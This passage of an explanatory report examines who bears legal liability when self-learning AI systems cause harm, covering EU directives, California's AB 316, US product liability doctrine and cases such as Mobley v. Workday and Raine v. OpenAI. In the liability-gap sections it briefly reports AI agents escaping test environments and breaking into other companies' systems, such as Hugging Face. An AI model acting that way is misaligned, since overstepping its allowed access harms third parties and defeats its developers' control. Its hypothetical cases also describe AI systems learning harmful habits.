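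If three clients had complained about jerking and the manager kept the robot in service, the client could make the case fairly easily by pointing to the complaints. If the company performed only 50 lifts a week, it would be harder to prove that it should have noticed dangerous pulls increasing from 1 in 100,000 lifts to 1 in 1,000, because even at the higher rate it would expect only one about every five months.

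In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists its main features: lower requirements for evidence, court powers to request evidence from AI providers, and a presumption of causation under certain conditions. In the robot case, a court might have been able to presume that ignoring the complaints led to the injury. But the proposal still based liability on fault. Covington's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* contrasts it with a study for the Parliament that recommended making defendants liable for harm from high-risk systems even if they were not at fault.

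The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between governments. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed criticism of EU regulation by US vice-president JD Vance at a summit in Paris, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025.

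Parliament was divided too. Its internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Axel Voss, the centre-right member in charge of the file, defended it. In *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Stieffatre quotes Voss's argument that Europe could perhaps combine its 27 different liability laws. In December 2025, the Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly not to challenge the withdrawal. The vote probably ended that proposal for good, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*.

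### The argument over a new liability law

The dispute resumed after AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable if a phone charger explodes, and that AI companies should face the same standard.

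*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) presents the supporters' legal case through Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act. He argues that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation, especially when a system makes decisions autonomously.

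The Commission's defence was mainly political. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said it had supported the directive but met "big reluctance" from national governments, and pointed out that the AI Act and the product liability directive already cover some of the same issues. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, objected to more regulation while European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports her view that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. In 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had wanted to apply the Act fully before rewriting liability rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

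Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the new directive already treats software that injures someone much like an exploding charger. Kokalari's answer has a bigger flaw. The AI Act may prevent harm, but Benifei is right that it has no general system for compensating victims, and applying it fully will not create one. Waiting to see how courts use the product liability directive has some merit, but it would reveal little about losses the directive excludes.

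The gap is clearest when a system causes harm during testing. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company, not a person. A person harmed in such an incident might also be unable to claim, since a developer is not liable as manufacturer for a product it has not yet released. Van Sparrentak wants a law that covers testing and development. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

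Reviving the 2022 proposal could therefore help someone who has poor evidence against a careless operator, but it would do little for a person who lost money through a learned behaviour that everyone had taken reasonable care to prevent. Covering that person would require extending strict liability to some financial losses. Legislators would have to decide which ones, since a single faulty update could cost millions of people small sums.

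### Which countries are ready?

As of 5 December 2026, no EU country had missed the 9 December deadline for writing the product liability directive into national law, but several seemed likely to. With less than four months left, Reed Smith had counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Another twelve countries had prepared draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

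*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and that it was officially published on 27 October. As of 4 December, Austria had only a ministry's draft, with no government bill before parliament.

A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a country writes it into national law. If a country is late in doing so, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. Someone injured there by a newly released robot may therefore first have to argue that the robot's software is a product.

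## Who pays under American law when a learned behaviour causes harm?

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's product liability directive. Someone injured by a learned behaviour usually sues under state law, much of which judges developed in cases about cars, factory machines and drugs. California has removed one defence that AI companies might have used, but companies there can still blame each other or their users. Such arguments are central to two prominent court cases. In one, a software maker blames the employers that use its product, and in the other, a chatbot's developer blames a user who died.

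### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to civil cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed the claimant. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers both locked and self-learning systems.

Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". A jury can assign shares of the fault to a supplier, an employer or a user, but not to an AI system, because it is not a legal person.

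In California, the developer of the pharmacy assistant that learned to leave out warnings about alcohol could not defend itself by saying that the assistant had taught itself the habit. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the habit, that the pharmacy ignored complaints, or that the customer had read the same warning on the packet. Matthias's excuse is therefore still available in a weaker form. A developer cannot rely on having lost control of the system, but it may be able to rely on having had no way to know what the system would learn, at least where the claimant has to prove carelessness. The law firm Baker Botts points out that AB 316 does not create strict liability.

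Supporters wanted to settle the point before companies began to litigate it. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's sponsors, compares AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't escape liability by blaming the dog. An AI system has no bank account or insurance, so a victim who could blame only the machine would get no compensation.

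The best-known attempt at the defence was in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites the case but acknowledges that no defendant is known to have won with such an argument.

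The bill's opponents, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted its aim but feared that judges would read it as banning any evidence about how an AI system worked, including evidence that someone else was at fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, the amendment ended the opposition. The Assembly's final vote was 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

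The amendment clarified the law and confirmed that it changes little. Courts would probably have rejected the banned argument anyway. The law may matter most to operators because, as Baker Botts notes, a company can't blame the AI even if it had little insight into how the model worked. Such a company has to show that its supplier was at fault, so it has a new reason to negotiate for access to the reward code and training records before it buys. No reported ruling seems to have applied AB 316 by early December 2026.

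### When the product changed after the sale

If the home-care robot that learned to jerk people out of their chairs had injured its client in the United States, the client could sue the maker on several grounds. The robot's learning would affect each one differently. A robot is clearly a product. Courts are less settled on whether software alone is one, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design-defect claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI.

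In many states, a claim for **design defect** requires the client to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. California also accepts a claim that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, a client in California can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

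Courts normally judge a design as it was when the product left the maker, and the robot was gentle then. The client's best reply is that the robot already contained its learning rule. If that rule could lead it to pull dangerously hard, and no separate controller limited the force, the design was unsafe from the start. The client has an easier argument if the maker sends out new checkpoints, because the maker then supplied the version that caused the injury. American courts have little experience with either argument.

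A claim for **failure to warn** concerns risks that the maker knew about or could have discovered. Many states also require a warning after the sale if the maker learns of a serious danger and can reach the product's users. A maker whose robots send it data every night can learn of dangers and reach users more easily than a company that sold a ladder ten years ago. The warning has to be specific enough to act on, such as "check the pulling force every month".

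**Negligence** means a failure to take reasonable care. It fits learning systems well because it can cover everything a company did after the sale, such as testing each update, answering complaints and restoring an old checkpoint. It can also apply to operators who only use the product, whom strict product liability usually doesn't cover. But the claimant has to prove carelessness, so the pharmacy customer who fell ill in the first week would probably lose.

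The maker may reply that someone else **substantially altered** the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where an employer had removed the guard from a meat grinder, the same court held that a maker may still have a duty to warn about alterations it can foresee, even when the alteration defeats a claim about the design.

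A care company that breaks a software lock and writes its own reward resembles the factory that cut the hole. The maker's defence is much weaker if the company used the maker's own training tool, because it was then using the product as sold. A robot that learns from ordinary lifts has been altered only through the process the maker built in. California's standard jury instructions make the defence harder still, because the maker must prove that the misuse or modification was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. A company that advertises a robot that learns from its users would struggle to prove that such learning was extraordinary.

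When several parties are at fault, **comparative fault** divides the cost among them. Suppose a jury in a California negligence case finds losses of $600,000 for treatment and lost income, and $400,000 for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the maker, 40 percent to the care company and 10 percent to the client, who ignored an instruction to keep still. The client's share of the fault reduces the total to $900,000. The client can collect all of the financial part, now $540,000, from either company, but each company owes only its own share for pain and suffering, which is $200,000 for the maker and $160,000 for the care company. If the care company is bankrupt, the maker pays $740,000 and the client loses the remaining $160,000.

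Many other states would give the client nothing if the client were mostly to blame, and a few would do so if the client were even slightly to blame. Like the European directive, American product liability law generally excludes purely financial losses, so the online shop's locked-out customers would need another kind of claim, such as breach of contract.

### Mobley v. Workday: the software maker and the employers

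Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. He was turned down every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this as a reason to end the case. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and Lin held that a software company can be an agent if employers have delegated a traditional hiring task to it, such as rejecting applicants. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by "saying that function has been handed over to someone else".

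Lin tested Workday's position with an imaginary case. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that buy it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer agreed that nobody could prove intentional discrimination by the employers unless they knew. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. Developers and operators of learning systems often divide knowledge and decisions in this way, so the ruling could matter well beyond Workday.

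If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the ruling does not treat the spreadsheet's maker as the employer's agent, because the program only carries out the employer's rule. The maker's liability therefore depends on whether the software takes part in the decision. A tool that has learned its own way of ranking people usually would, so its maker could be liable.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. She let Mobley continue with claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others. These claims suit learned behaviour because an applicant doesn't have to show that anyone intended the result.

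In Winston Cooks' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Mobley's lawyers alleged that Workday's tools learn from use, and warned of "AI drift". They claimed that when the tools detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group, the tools recommend fewer of them to that employer. If this were true, employers would be training the system through their choices, much as in the recruitment feedback loop that the EU AI Act is meant to prevent.

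But no court has found the allegation to be true. The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) connects it to a feature called Workday Assessment Connector. Workday's lawyers told Lin, without offering evidence, that the feature only links employers to other companies' AI. The applicants have since replaced that complaint, and by November 2026 Workday was listing three challenged features, none of them the connector. The case is therefore good evidence of how courts divide liability between a software maker and its customers, but not of what a self-learning system did.

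If the allegation were proved, each side would be partly right, because the employers would have supplied the bias and Workday's software would have turned it into recommendations. Lin has not decided how much of any effect comes from the employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms, but she held in 2025 that this could be examined for all the applicants together.

A June 2026 ruling made it harder for Workday to defend itself under California law by pointing to its customers' responsibility. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that Workday's liability depends on its own conduct, and that a court doesn't first have to find an employer liable. Workday can still argue that its tools didn't cause the rejections. In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims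 (Law360, 2026).

That argument about causation is now central. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin not to let the applicants sue as a class and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday adds that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, both from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

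This comparison is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a feature halves an older applicant's chance of an interview, from 4 percent to 2 percent. Someone who sends ten applications to employers that use the feature and ten to employers that don't still has a 54 percent chance of getting no interviews at all. Individual experiences with the two groups would look much the same despite the serious harm, and only totals for many applicants could reveal the difference.

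The applicants may struggle to produce those totals. Workday says their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained didn't include it. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its own bias-testing data, ruling that lawyer-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). So a company can test for drift and withhold some of the results from the people the drift may have harmed. Lin will hear Workday's two requests on 9 March 2027.

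### Raine v. OpenAI: the developer and the user

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims of negligence and of strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the parents' allegation that the death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

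OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted in PC Gamer). It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

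AB 316 does not stop OpenAI from arguing this, because the company is blaming a person, not the machine. California's rule on misuse is a bigger obstacle. A distressed teenager talking about suicide to a chatbot that will discuss almost anything is hard to call unforeseeable. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, which suggests the company had foreseen the possibility. If its monitoring flagged Adam's messages, as his parents allege, the argument is even weaker. A jury could still treat a user's conduct as comparative fault and reduce the damages, and the 100 referrals to help may matter to whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

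The main claims concern how OpenAI designed ChatGPT and don't depend on Adam's conversations having changed the model's parameters. ChatGPT could adapt to a user by storing details in memory, but this doesn't change the parameters. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it had trained partly on users' ratings, about two weeks after Adam died, so the update played no part in his death. No reported ruling seems to have decided whether the misuse defence succeeds.

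### The attorneys general

States have since brought their own cases. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

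These allegations don't depend on ChatGPT learning after release either. A state that accuses a company of misdescribing its product needs to show what the company told people and what the product did, not how the product acquired the fault. This could be useful in cases of drift: if a company advertises a safety test from January and an update in March makes the result untrue, a state could challenge the advertisement without tracing the change to anyone's feedback. In early December, the October suits were less than two months old, too recent to show how courts will respond.

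### Laws that divide the duties in advance

Courts divide responsibility in a lawsuit only after someone has been hurt. Some legislators want to define developers' and operators' duties in advance.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. The claim would cover unsafe design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product, and would include strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability, which could affect the caps in model suppliers' standard terms.

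For a self-learning system, much would depend on what counts as a substantial modification. The online shop that retrained its customer-service model every week chose the reward, so it might count as having modified the model. But it used its supplier's training service as the supplier intended. A court that treated every such customer as a developer would relieve the supplier of responsibility for a penalty setting that let the model move further each week. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

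Colorado went further in 2024 by passing a law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the system. Developers also had to supply documentation, and deployers had to assess the system's effects, and do so again after an "intentional and substantial modification".

Colorado's law made an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change that resulted from learning did not count as a modification if the deployer or its contractor had determined the change in advance during the first impact assessment and the technical documentation included it. The EU AI Act has a similar exception, but it has the provider plan the learning, while Colorado gave that job to the deployer. An employer that bought a self-learning recruitment tool would have needed the developer's help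 to do this properly.

The exception never took effect. Colorado's legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower one on automated decisions, Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The replacement drops the compulsory impact assessments that the exception relied on. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the 2024 law, so it would not have given a rejected applicant a new way to claim compensation.

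Texas's AI law took effect on the same day as AB 316 but concentrates on intentional misconduct, according to Baker Botts. Such a law will rarely apply to a learned behaviour, since the developer usually didn't intend it.

The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws but had not overridden these by early December 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and criticised Colorado's in the same order. An executive order can't override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling, so AB 316 remains in force.
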